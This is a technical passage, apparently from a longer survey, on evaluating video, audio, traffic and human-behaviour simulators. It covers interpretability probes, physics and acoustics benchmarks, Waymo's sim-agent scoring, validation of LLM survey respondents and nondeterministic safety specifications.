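LTX-Video's lead is misleading because the model barely moved the camera, so the target never left the picture. MAGI benefited similarly in PhysicsLENS, where its clips were nearly still. An out-of-view test should give no credit unless the object actually left the view. Chen and colleagues measure how closely the camera followed its instructions but report this as a separate score.

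The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *世界模型评测的最大盲区，被这个新基准捅破了* (2026) that one of the generators, LingBot-World, made objects vanish, jump to another place, turn into different objects or return to their original state. The most common fault was an invented background in the rendered scenes and a change in the object's identity in the real ones. With a filling glass, a checker is most likely to miss a return to an earlier state, because the picture looks normal. The checker would catch it by measuring the water level before and after the gap.

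### Reading a model's internal state

A clip may fail to show a property that the network has nevertheless registered somewhere in its internal numbers. Researchers look for such information with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model itself stays unchanged. If $z$ is the list of activations in one layer, the probe computes

$$s = w \cdot z + b$$

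and answers "plausible" if $s$ is positive and "implausible" if it is negative. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on labelled videos, and the accuracy comes from videos that the probe hasn't seen.

A video generator normally starts from random noise and removes it step by step, so it has no activations for an existing video. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, obtain them by running the process backwards. A compression network turns the video into a compact code $Z_1$, and the generator's own velocity $v_\theta$, which normally moves noise towards a finished video, is subtracted in small steps:

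$$Z_{t_k} = Z_{t_{k+1}} - \Delta t_k\, v_\theta(Z_{t_{k+1}}, t_{k+1})$$

The probes then read the activations at each step. The test videos came from IntPhys and InfLevel, two collections that pair possible events with impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes while hidden behind a screen.

Averaged over all layers, probes on WAN-1.3B, a small video generator, classified 81.27% of the videos correctly, compared with 71.36% for one version of V-JEPA 2. The best WAN layer reached 88.9%. Probes on the compact codes alone did no better than guessing, so the generator's layers must have made the difference detectable. In a separate test with thrown balls, probes that output numbers recovered the starting position almost perfectly from all three generators tested, and the starting speed nearly as well.

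With 20 backward steps instead of 100, the probes' accuracy dropped from 82% to 57%, although WAN still reproduced the video with only a mild loss of quality.

The type of probe matters too. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared linear probes with "attentive" ones, small networks that can relate different moments of a video to one another. V-JEPA learns by predicting representations, VideoMAE by filling in hidden parts of a video, and LTX-Video by generating. The table gives the percentage of scenes or pairs in which the probe got every video right:

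| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | Minimal Video Pairs, linear | Minimal Video Pairs, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| Guessing | 17 | 17 | 25 | 25 |

With linear probes, the generator did about as well as V-JEPA and better than VideoMAE. With attentive probes, it came last on both tests. The IntPhys 2 results come from only 51 test scenes, so small differences between them mean little. Together, the two studies show that all these models contain physical information, but not which kind of training produces more of it.

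### Information that the model may not use

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain certain information, but Punzo and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether the model uses it. For example, a layer might have two activations, one that tracks a box's mass and one that tracks its position and speed. If the later layers compute the next frame from the second alone, a probe can read the mass perfectly even though mass has no effect on how far the box slides. Recognising an impossible event in an existing video is also a different task from generating a possible one.

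We can test whether the model uses the physical information that a probe reads by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time during generation and used their probes to score the resulting videos. In WAN, noise did the most damage in the early layers, especially around the third to fifth, although the probes worked best on a much later layer. But noise disturbs everything in a layer, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the physical information. A more precise test would change only the direction $w$ that the probe reads as mass, and check whether the box then slides a different distance.

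Another approach tests whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, without examining its activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the networks' next turns were legal, and probes recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time, so by these measures the networks had learned the map.

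Legal next steps are weak evidence, though. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board. A video in which each frame follows plausibly from the last may be similarly weak evidence.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, in which two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, must allow the same continuations. The networks scored 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50 out of 1, depending on the type of route in the training data. The map they reconstructed from one network's routes contained streets with impossible directions and streets that crossed over others.

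These faults made the networks less reliable after detours. One network, trained on approximately shortest routes, produced valid routes 96% of the time. That rate fell to 64% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and to 4% when they replaced 10%. A network trained on random routes performed far better under these changes, which suggests that varied actions in the training data help. The same kind of test would suit a video simulator. If two clips reach the same scene in different ways, for example with and without the camera looking away, they should continue in the same way.

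A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems. The network predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The study then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet from a small number of examples. A network that had learned Newton's law, $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, should have predicted the remaining forces accurately, but this one predicted them poorly. An automatic search for a formula that fit its predictions gave a different and meaningless law for each sample of solar systems, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$.

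Part of this failure may be another identification problem. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but when the sun is much heavier, that mass has almost no effect on the orbit and can hardly be inferred from it. Unknown masses don't explain the poor predictions within our own solar system, however, because the examples there included the true forces on the same planets. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello, which often reconstructed a board that was wrong but had the same legal moves as the true one.

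### Which variable means "person"?

Reading a specification directly from a model's internal state requires knowing which variable corresponds to each word. *the pointers problem*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, describes this difficulty in general terms. A model may contain a chair, but someone must still find the function that connects it to the chair in the world. An earlier essay, *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values depend on variables in people's own world models, and that people infer these variables rather than observe them directly. Another model may have no matching variable.

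For a requirement such as "the robot never touches a person", a researcher could train a probe on clips with and without people. But several different variables may fit the training clips equally well:

| Scene | Person present | Human shape in view | Something moves by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker walking past | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty workshop | No | No | No |
| Mannequin | No | Yes | No |
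| Worker asleep under a blanket | Yes | No | No |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | No | No | Yes |

The first two scenes can't distinguish between the three columns, but the last three can, so the probe's test set needs scenes like those. It also needs scenes in which the person leaves the picture, because a robot can still hit a worker who is off camera. The researcher should also change the variable and check that the simulated future changes accordingly. If suppressing "person" has no effect on what the worker does next, the probe has probably found a label that the simulator doesn't use.

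A network trained to predict video may have no internal variable for harm, because representing an injury that never affects a recorded frame would do little to improve its predictions. A probe trained on clips of accidents will still produce an output for every scene, but it may have learned to detect falls and bright blood, in which case it would miss a strained back.

Training the simulator to output "person" or "harm" as an extra signal removes the need to search for a variable that represents these concepts, but the signal is only as accurate as the labels used to train it. A formal specification can also define "person" by a neural network's output, in which case the network's mistakes become part of the specification.

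## Checking generated sound

A robot that knocks on a closed box may be able to tell from the sound whether the box is full, which it couldn't tell from a photograph. Many video generators now produce sound as well, and video-to-audio models add it to silent footage. Specifications for these models can include requirements for sound, and formulas from acoustics turn many of these requirements into testable conditions.

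### What a specification can require

*Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 41 relations between what a clip shows and what it should sound like. The most basic are that the sound matches the visible object and doesn't start before its cause. Others concern pitch. A string's frequency is proportional to $1/L$, where $L$ is the vibrating length, and a bar's is proportional to $1/L^2$. Halving the free length of a guitar string therefore raises the note by one octave, while halving the part of a ruler that sticks out over a table edge raises it by two.

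Loudness depends on distance. In open air, if a small source of constant power moves from distance $d_1$ to $d_2$, its level changes by

$$\Delta L = -20 \log_{10} \frac{d_2}{d_1} \text{ decibels}$$

A sound's level drops by 6 decibels each time the distance from its source doubles, so a car that drives from 10 to 40 metres away should become 12 decibels quieter. Indoors the drop is smaller because the walls reflect sound.

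Distance also delays the sound. At 343 metres per second, the sound of a hammer blow 100 metres away arrives 0.29 seconds after the visible contact, or about seven frames at 24 frames per second. A check that requires the sound to start at the moment of contact works well for a cup on a table, but it would reject real footage of a distant building site.

A room adds *reverberation*. The reverberation time $T_{60}$, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels, follows approximately from the room's volume $V$ and from the area $S_j$ and absorption coefficient $\alpha_j$ of each surface:

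$$T_{60} = 0.161\,\frac{V}{\sum_j S_j \alpha_j}$$

A bare room of 5 by 4 by 3 metres whose surfaces absorb 5% of the sound has a reverberation time of 2.1 seconds. Covering the floor with a thick carpet that absorbs 50% reduces it to 0.7 seconds.

### Measuring a single clip

*AcoustiTrace* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tests eight such relations on nine generators. To check loudness against distance, one model outlines the moving source, another estimates how its distance changes, and a program compares the sound level with the formula above. The scale of the picture cancels out, as in the ratio tests for motion. The program uses the distances in the generated video, even if the prompt specified different ones. The test excludes clips in which the car never drives away, because there is nothing to measure.

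For reverberation, a fine-tuned VLM estimates $T_{60}$ from the picture, and a program measures it from how a clap fades. A clip gets full marks if the two values are within a factor of 1.5, and zero if they differ by a factor of three or more.

Good timing did not predict how well a model handled other acoustics. Given text prompts, Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1 both scored 99 out of 100 for not letting sounds start before their causes, but Seedance scored only 24 for reverberation, while Veo scored 74. The timing test is lenient because it penalizes only sounds that come too early, so a sound that comes half a second late can pass.

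The reverberation scores are less precise than they appear. The VLM was trained on simulated acoustics in 83 scanned scenes, and its main test used other views of the same scenes. On real recordings of 26 claps, the estimates from the picture and from the sound typically differed by a factor of 1.21, which is close enough to detect a threefold error. The researchers had a measured value for only one real room, a music room, where the VLM estimated 1.10 seconds against a measured 1.26. The program also couldn't make the comparison for about half of Seedance's clips.

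The distance formula can guide a sound generator as well as score its output. Li, Cao and colleagues kept LTX-2.3's videos fixed and regenerated the sound with and without a penalty for departing from the formula. The penalty improved the fit in 80% of cases and raised the average $R^2$ from 0.71 to 0.86. LTX-2.3's original soundtracks already scored 0.82, so the improvement over them was much smaller. The test is also circular, like the repairs guided by NeuS-V, because the same formula guides the generation and scores the result.

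### Changing one physical factor

A single clip often doesn't determine the correct sound. A viewer can't see how thick a mug is, so a range of pitches would be plausible when a spoon strikes it. A tester can still change one factor and check whether the sound changes as it would in reality, as with the matched prompts for heavy and ordinary boxes.

*PhyAVBench* (Xie, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains 337 groups of paired prompts built this way. One pair contrasts pouring water into a glass with pouring it into a plastic cup, and another contrasts a bathroom with a gymnasium. For the real sounds, 184 participants recorded 11,605 new videos, an average of 17 per prompt. Because the videos are new, they can't already be in the training data of existing models.

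An audio network called CLAP converts each recording into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the sound. Let $v_{\text{real}}$ be the average embedding of the real recordings for the second prompt minus that for the first, and let $v_{\text{gen}}$ be the same difference for one generated pair. The Contrastive Physical Response Score (CPRS) combines the direction of the change with its size:

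$$c = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{v_{\text{gen}} \cdot v_{\text{real}}}{\lVert v_{\text{gen}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{real}}\rVert} + 1\right), \qquad p = \frac{v_{\text{gen}} \cdot v_{\text{real}}}{\lVert v_{\text{real}}\rVert^2}$$

$$\text{CPRS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(c + e^{-5(p-1)^2}\right)$$

A change identical to the real one scores 1. One in exactly the right direction but half as large scores 0.64, and one in the opposite direction scores close to zero. A change unrelated to the real one has $c = 0.5$ and $p = 0$, which gives 0.25, so this is the value to compare the results with:

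| Model, given text | CPRS |
|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 0.451 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.412 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 0.404 |
| Kling 2.6 | 0.372 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.356 |
| Ovi | 0.329 |
| LTX | 0.324 |
| JavisDiT | 0.294 |
| JavisDiT++ | 0.284 |

Xie and colleagues tested the first five models, which are commercial, on 100 randomly chosen pairs and the others on all 337. Video-to-audio models scored between 0.302 (FoleyCrafter) and 0.400 (MMAudio). Models that started from an image and text scored between 0.273 and 0.361.

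Even Sora 2 is closer to 0.25 than to 1. But a single pair of real recordings would probably score below 1 too, because two takes also differ in the force of the hand and the position of the microphone, and averaging removes much of that variation from $v_{\text{real}}$. Veo 3.1 had the best synchronisation of all the models by one common measure but came fifth on CPRS.

In a separate study, 74 people rated how well the change in sound matched the change in the prompts. Across the nine models in the table, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with CPRS and 0.86 with a simpler score that doesn't use pairs, the CLAP similarity between a prompt and its sound. With only nine models, the advantage of CPRS is uncertain.

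CPRS also can't replace a measurement in decibels. Li, Cao and colleagues generated 300 pairs from PhyAVBench's prompts about near and distant sources, and found a weak negative correlation between CPRS and their own distance score. Some pairs scored above 0.5 on CPRS even though the more distant source was louder. An embedding represents the whole sound, so a change in tone or background noise may outweigh a wrong change in level.

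Reverberation is among the easier categories in PhyAVBench, with an average CPRS of 0.407, but it is one of the hardest tests in AcoustiTrace. Both results can be correct, because a model may have learned that a gymnasium echoes more than a bathroom without getting the length of either echo right.

### Whether the model uses the picture

A caption can name the material, so a model could base the sound on the word "metal" alone. Li, Gururani and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Single-Factor Physical Video-to-Audio Generation* (2026) by running video-to-audio models with and without captions. Their benchmark, FlatSounds, has 185 clips of everyday indoor sounds, many in pairs that differ in one factor, such as how full a jar is. They stretched or compressed one video of each pair in time so that the visible hits matched those in the other.

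Each model generated ten soundtracks per video, and a program measured nine features:

- how quickly the sound reaches its peak, how quickly it fades, and how strongly it fluctuates;
- the reverberation time, and the ratio of direct to reverberant sound;
- the pitch, and three properties of the spectrum related to brightness and roughness.

The *Confidence* score is the share of soundtracks in which a feature behaves as expected, with less weight for soundtracks that miss hits or don't fit the caption. *Hit Coverage* is the percentage of visible hits that have a sound at the right time, within a tolerance of 100 to 250 milliseconds.

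| Model | Confidence, with caption | Confidence, without | Hit Coverage, with caption | Hit Coverage, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAudio-Phys | 0.306 | 0.289 | 82.7% | 83.7% |
| Hunyuan-V2A | 0.305 | 0.296 | 90.2% | 91.5% |
| ThinkSound | 0.228 | 0.219 | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| MMAudio | 0.226 | 0.221 | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| FoleyCrafter | 0.205 | 0.217 | 66.5% | 83.4% |

Captions improved physical correctness for four of the five models but worsened timing for all five. The average timing error of the detected hits also rose with captions, for example from 56.2 to 57.7 milliseconds for MMAudio. The same detector measured an error of 17 milliseconds on the real soundtracks. Li, Gururani and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the text to determine which sound to generate and on the video to determine when, and that a caption interferes with matching the exact moment of contact.

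The effect is consistent in direction but small, apart from FoleyCrafter's drop in Hit Coverage. The low Confidence scores without captions are better evidence that the models make little use of visible materials. In those runs, a model could determine whether a spoon was metal or wood only from the picture, and no model scored above 0.296. When a test checks whether a feature rises or falls as it should, a soundtrack that changed at random would change in the right direction up to half the time, before the deductions for small changes and poor timing. A score near 0.3 may therefore be no better than guessing. The models do use the picture for timing, since without a caption they have no other information about when the hits happen.

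Training on better captions may help a model interpret the picture. MMAudio-Phys is a version of MMAudio fine-tuned on captions that describe materials and physical causes. Without any caption at test time, it scored 0.289, compared with 0.221 for the original. The fine-tuning also included additional recordings, so the captions may not explain all of the improvement.

The opposite test changes something that shouldn't affect the sound, such as the colour of a mug. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) turns this into a training penalty,

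$$\mathcal{L}_{cf} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x, s) - f(x', s)\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the generated sound, $s$ the scene, $x$ the original video and $x'$ the same event with a different appearance. A model that ignores the picture completely would have a penalty of zero, so a tester needs both kinds of pair. The method also requires someone to know which visual features are irrelevant. Colour usually is, but the sheen of a surface may be the only sign that it is metal.

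### What listeners accept

Cui and colleagues asked trained annotators yes-or-no questions about clips generated from 268 prompts, with three annotators per clip. Seedance 2.0 met every physical requirement for picture, sound and the match between them in 66% of clips, Kling 3.0 Omni in 34%, Veo 3.1 in 22% and LTX-2.3 in 10%. Seedance's rate was 73% for scenes that stayed the same and 55% for scenes in which an action should change the sound.

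Simulated speech failed in a similar way. In one Kling clip, a person keeps talking while going underwater. The voice dips at the right moment but remains almost fully intelligible, as if played through a mild audio filter. Veo gave a small dog the same deep bark as a large one. Both sounds came at the right time, so a synchronisation test would have passed them.

Other prompts described sounds that contradict physics, such as a splash when a ball bounces on a dry gym floor. For that prompt, Seedance added a thin layer of water to the floor. It met the physical requirements of only 21% of these prompts, which suggests that it has learned strong associations between sights and sounds. These help it produce the right kind of sound, but they don't ensure the right pitch or echo.

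As a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the annotators on the physics of the sound in 62% of cases by itself, and in 77% when it could use tools that measure pitch, loudness and reverberation.

### Recordings as a standard

Film sound is an unreliable model of real acoustics. Editors often add footsteps and impacts afterwards, and a distant explosion is usually heard at the same moment as the flash. A generator trained on films could learn to leave out the real delay between flash and sound, and viewers used to films might prefer the result. Li, Cao and colleagues excluded music and sound-effect libraries from their reference recordings, but a generator's makers may not have excluded them from its training data.

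Ordinary recordings have problems too. Many phones adjust their recording level automatically, which can reduce the 6-decibel drop. The ringing of a metal sheet can fade more slowly than the room's echo, so a program may misidentify the ringing as reverberation. When Li, Gururani and colleagues recorded a spoon hitting a metal cup four times, the ringing produced extra peaks that their program counted as hits, so they had to check the timings by hand.

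Comparing a generated sound with one particular recording can also be too strict. AcoustiTrace does this for the attack, the rise from 10% to 90% of the peak level, by comparing the generated attack time $T_g$ with the time $T_r$ in a real recording of the same object:

$$S = 100\,\exp\left(-\frac{|\ln (T_g/T_r)|}{0.35}\right)$$

The program measures attacks in steps of 5.8 milliseconds, and 35 of the 44 real recordings used to check it had attacks two steps long. A generated attack of three steps would score 31 out of 100, although a slightly softer blow to the same object might also lengthen the attack by one step. With several recordings of each event, like those in PhyAVBench, a tester could measure how much real attacks vary and accept any generated sound whose attack falls within that range.

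## Checking simulated people

A specification of a simulated person needs three levels. The body must keep the right number of limbs, stable proportions and one identity. Its movements must stay within what joints and muscles allow. The person must also behave as people do in that situation, which is the hardest part to specify because many different actions are normal. There is no equation for whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road, as there is for how far a pushed box slides.

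### Bodies and movements

*VBench-2.0* (2025), a benchmark for generated video, tests anatomy with three neural networks, one each for the body, hands and face. A detector finds each person in a frame, and the person counts as abnormal if any network's anomaly score is above its threshold. Separate tests check whether the person's identity and clothes stay the same.

When *SynthForensics* (2026) applied these tests to recent generators, scores for identity and clothing were nearly perfect, while anatomy scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.96. The generator with the lowest anatomy score was daVinci-MagiHuman, which specialises in people. The anatomy networks were trained partly on about 1,000 clips from two older generators, so they may miss mistakes that only newer generators make. *Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025) describes a different learned measure, which ranked four generators on VBench-2.0's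 anatomy clips exactly as human raters did, though a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of doing the same.

An anomaly score doesn't show how far an elbow bent the wrong way. *HumanScore* (2026) measures this by fitting a jointed skeleton and a body surface to the person in each frame. It then compares lengths, angles and speeds with limits from biomechanics. The test clips cover 51 kinds of movement, from 13 generators. All scores are out of 100:

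| Violation | Best generator | Real videos |
|---|---|---|
| Extra limbs | 96.1 | 100 |
| Bones that change length | 94.9 | 92.0 |
| Joints bent beyond their limits | 86.8 | 99.9 |
| Body parts that pass through each other | 90.3 | 89.1 |
| Movement faster than people can manage | 97.1 | 97.7 |
| Jerky movement | 98.6 | 98.6 |

Real bones don't change length within a clip, so the eight points that real videos lose on bone length must come from the measurement, which infers a three-dimensional skeleton from one camera. Bone length and self-collision therefore can't distinguish a good generator from reality, but joint limits can, with a gap of 13 points. Overall, real videos averaged 96.2, the best generator (Seedance 1.0 Pro fast) 92.6 and the worst (CogVideoX-5B) 74.8.

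Five of the six tests combine their frame-by-frame results in the same way:

$$S = 100\,(1 - 0.5f - 0.3s - 0.2p)$$

Here $f$ is the share of frames with a violation, $s$ is the average severity in those frames, and $p$ is the longest unbroken run of violations as a share of the clip. An elbow that bends backwards at half the maximum severity for 12 consecutive frames out of 120 gives a score of 78. If it instead bends at full severity in a single frame, the score is 69, even though that frame could easily be a tracking error. HumanScore filters out low-confidence detections to limit the effect of such errors. The ranking of generators barely changed with other skeleton-fitting tools, so it is more trustworthy than the score of any one clip.

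The table has no tests of balance or foot contact. A person who stands still must keep their centre of mass above the area enclosed by their feet, and a foot that carries weight shouldn't slide or sink into the floor. HumanScore's developers tried tests of contact, support and forces but dropped them, because one camera doesn't reliably show whether a foot is touching the floor or hovering just above it, and a jumping person is supposed to be unsupported. A simulated person who glides across the floor with normal joint angles could therefore pass all six tests. A simulated person who hardly moves could also pass them, just as the frozen blocks scored well on friction.

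Real bodies also vary. HumanScore acknowledges that very flexible people can exceed the published joint limits. A condition such as "every hand has five fingers" would reject an accurate simulation of someone who has lost a finger. A safer condition is that the body has the same parts in the last frame as in the first, except for anything the scene is meant to change.

### Traffic: 32 futures and one recording

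The most widely used test of simulated road users is a public competition run by Waymo, a driverless-car company. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. A simulator receives a map and about one second of recorded movement for every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a scene, and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Only one real future exists, so the scoring program estimates how probable that future would be if the 32 simulated ones showed the true range of behaviour.

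1. For each road user, the program collects one feature, such as speed, from all 32 futures and makes a histogram.
2. It looks up the probability $p_t$ that the histogram gives to the recorded value at each time step $t$.
3. It takes the geometric mean of these probabilities, which gives the feature's score $m$.
4. It averages the features with fixed weights $w_j$ that add up to 1.

$$m = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}, \qquad M = \sum_j w_j\, m_j$$

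The features cover speed and acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions, distance to the road's edge and leaving the road. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, the 2025 version also includes running red lights.

Suppose a recorded car spends half its time in a speed range that contains 40% of the simulated speeds, and the other half in a range that contains 10%. Its speed score is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.1} = 0.2$. Even a perfect copy can score below 1, because the histogram doesn't record when each speed occurred. A car that spends equal time in four speed ranges scores 0.25 when all 32 simulated futures match the recording exactly.

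Scores therefore need reference points. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that in the 2025 version, copies of the recordings score 0.833, and a simulator in which everyone keeps their last speed and direction scores 0.399. *TrajTok*, which won the 2025 competition, scored 0.7852, and *AutoWorld* (2026) later reached 0.7865. *RLFTSim* (2026) got 0.7857, but this is weak evidence of realism because it used the competition's score as its training reward.

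### What a high traffic score leaves open

Traffic simulators with good realism scores still produce too many collisions. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, counted collisions among all moving road users, while the competition's realism score covers only some of them. They found collisions in 5.2% of recorded scenes, compared with 15.1% and 15.7% of scenes from two simulators that scored about 0.76 in the same study.

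Their explanation is that the recordings come from a car with a limited view. If another driver brakes for an obstacle that this car can't see, the recording shows a stop with no visible reason, and a simulator trained on it learns to stop for no reason. In one of their examples, a simulated car that halts in the middle of an empty road scores 0.612, while one that sensibly drives on scores 0.510. When Wang, Xiang and colleagues steered a simulator away from collisions and traffic violations, collisions fell to 10.8% of scenes, but the realism score also fell, to 0.72. The steering used nearly the same rules as the evaluation, so the drop in collisions is partly circular. The drop in realism doesn't have this problem, and it shows that safer traffic can score lower.

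In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested an artificial driver that copies the recordings exactly, except that it never collides or leaves the road. It scored only 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. About 4% of recorded trajectories contain a collision, and a simulator scores higher by reproducing these collisions, even though Cornelisse considers them almost certainly labelling errors. The score also depends little on how severe the collisions are. Adding one collision to each of the 32 simulated futures lowered it from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding a collision at every time step of a single future barely changed it.

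Rare behaviour is largely untested. Montali and colleagues point out that the recordings contain few examples of distracted driving or near misses, and that several entrants designed their simulators to minimise collisions. Such a simulator might score well but still be far too easy a test for a driverless car. The competition also leaves out anyone who enters the scene after the first second, such as a child who runs out from between parked cars.

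Reactions to a new kind of vehicle are even harder to check, because the simulated person has to respond to the system being tested. In the competition, entrants also simulate the driverless car, and the program scores it on how closely it imitates the recorded one. AutoWorld let outside software drive that car. The rate of collisions between the car and simulated road users was 10.5% with a rule-based driver and 13.1% with a learned one, compared with 34.5% and 38.3% for an earlier simulator, Nexus. The simulated drivers could cope with an unfamiliar car, but the test has no record of how real drivers would have treated it.

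People could also start driving more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, which would undermine a safety record from earlier miles (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*). Replaying recorded traffic can't reveal this change, because the recorded people can't react. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*) put one simulated driver among replayed ones and counted at-fault collisions separately, because some replayed cars drove into it from behind. An imitation-based simulator trained on the full Waymo data caused a collision in 1.6% of scenes, compared with 0.7% for simulated drivers that had practised mostly against copies of themselves, with only 30 minutes of human driving as a guide.

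### Opinions and decisions

Language models can also play survey respondents, and here a tester can ask the real person the same question. The best-known study of this kind, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), built one simulated respondent for each of 1,052 people from an interview with that person. Both then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The real participants answered it again two weeks later, because people don't always repeat their own answers. The main measure takes this into account:

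$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of answers the simulation got right}}{\text{share of answers the person repeated}}$$

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a later simulation study, summarises the result as 85%. That is an impressive average, but the results for single questions with GPT-4o are uneven. On spending for space exploration, the simulations were right 33% of the time, the same as guessing among the three possible answers. On whether men are better suited to politics than women, they were right 78% of the time, but the correlation with people's real answers was only 0.28. High accuracy with a low correlation usually means that most people gave the same answer. Other questions concern facts, such as where someone lived at 16, that may have come up in the interview.

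Other studies compare whole groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated distribution to match the real one. On held-out questions from surveys that the model had seen in training, the distance was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% when the national figure was used for every group. The simulation was therefore only 1.1 percentage points better than the simplest method. Its advantage was clearer in predicting which way groups differ, which it did correctly 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the statistical model.

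Group averages can hide serious errors. If half of a group strongly supports a policy and half strongly opposes it, the average is the same as if everyone were neutral. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared simulated respondents with the people they simulated on a questionnaire about intuitive and quantitative skills. The averages were similar, but the simulated answers consistently varied less from person to person. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) therefore calls for testing each simulated person against answers that the real person gave but the model hasn't seen. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) uses this design, giving a model one person's past answers, or a profile written from them, and asking it to predict that person's remaining answers.

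*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) recommends checking that a questionnaire measures the same trait in simulated respondents as in people before comparing their scores.

Reproducing an experiment is a different task, because the simulation has to change its behaviour by the right amount when the situation changes. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) summarises earlier work, including large replications in which simulated and human effects agreed closely, and studies in which effects had the wrong size and differences between subgroups disappeared. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reruns published experiments from start to finish with simulated participants and concludes that current ones fall short of human behaviour.

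A simulation may also match a famous experiment because the model has memorized the result. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which, in 53% of the cases examined, GPT-4o and Qwen3 identified the experiment they were in. That study set six requirements for a fair simulation, including that participants can't guess the hypothesis and that the instructions don't dictate the outcome. Under these requirements, many previously reported social effects did not appear. Testing simulations against new, unpublished experiments is the obvious safeguard against memorization.

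The wider criticism is that many researchers don't check their simulations properly. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026), citing a review by Larooij and Törnberg, calls this a validation crisis because many studies rely on people's impressions of plausibility or on aggregate statistics. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that the audits should come first. A minimal audit would reorder and reword the questions, since language models' survey answers can depend on both order and wording.

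Small groups need separate tests because an overall accuracy figure can hide errors in how a model simulates them. A group that makes up 1% of the sample can change that figure by at most one percentage point. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of validation methods, describes an experiment on one such error, with 3,200 participants and 16 identities. The experiment measured whether a model told to answer as a member of a group sounded more like that group's members or like outsiders describing them.

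### A set of permitted behaviours

A specification doesn't have to predict what a person will do. It can list everything the person might do, and the tester can then require the robot or car to be safe in every case. Computer scientists call a model like this *nondeterministic*, because it allows several next steps without giving their probabilities. If $B(h)$ is the set of behaviours permitted after history $h$, an action $a$ is acceptable only if

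$$\text{safe}(a, b) \quad \text{for every } b \in B(h)$$

A specification that allows a range of behavior fits the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, in which Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover all relevant future effects and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too many. It also suits people better than a single prediction does, because waiting and crossing are both normal for a pedestrian, and the specification is correct in either case.

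The cost is over-caution. Suppose pedestrians stand all along a street, two metres from a car's path, and the specification permits any of them to step out at any moment at 2 metres per second. Someone can then be in front of the car after $t_p = 1$ second. Let the car react in $t_r = 0.5$ seconds and brake at $a = 6$ m/s². Anyone closer than $v\,t_p$ ahead is too late to get in front of it, so the car must be able to stop within that distance:

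$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le v\,t_p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le 2a\,(t_p - t_r)$$

The limit is 6 metres per second, or about 22 km/h. If the pedestrians stand one metre from the car's path, $t_p$ is half a second and the limit is zero, so the car could not drive down an ordinary busy street.

Smaller sets allow more useful behaviour. If the specification assumes that nobody steps out without first turning towards the road, and that turning takes a quarter of a second, the limit at one metre rises from zero to 11 km/h. But each such assumption can be false for some people, such as a child chasing a ball or someone who stumbles backwards off the kerb. In the earlier notation, $W \subseteq S$ then no longer holds, and a proof based on the smaller set doesn't cover them.

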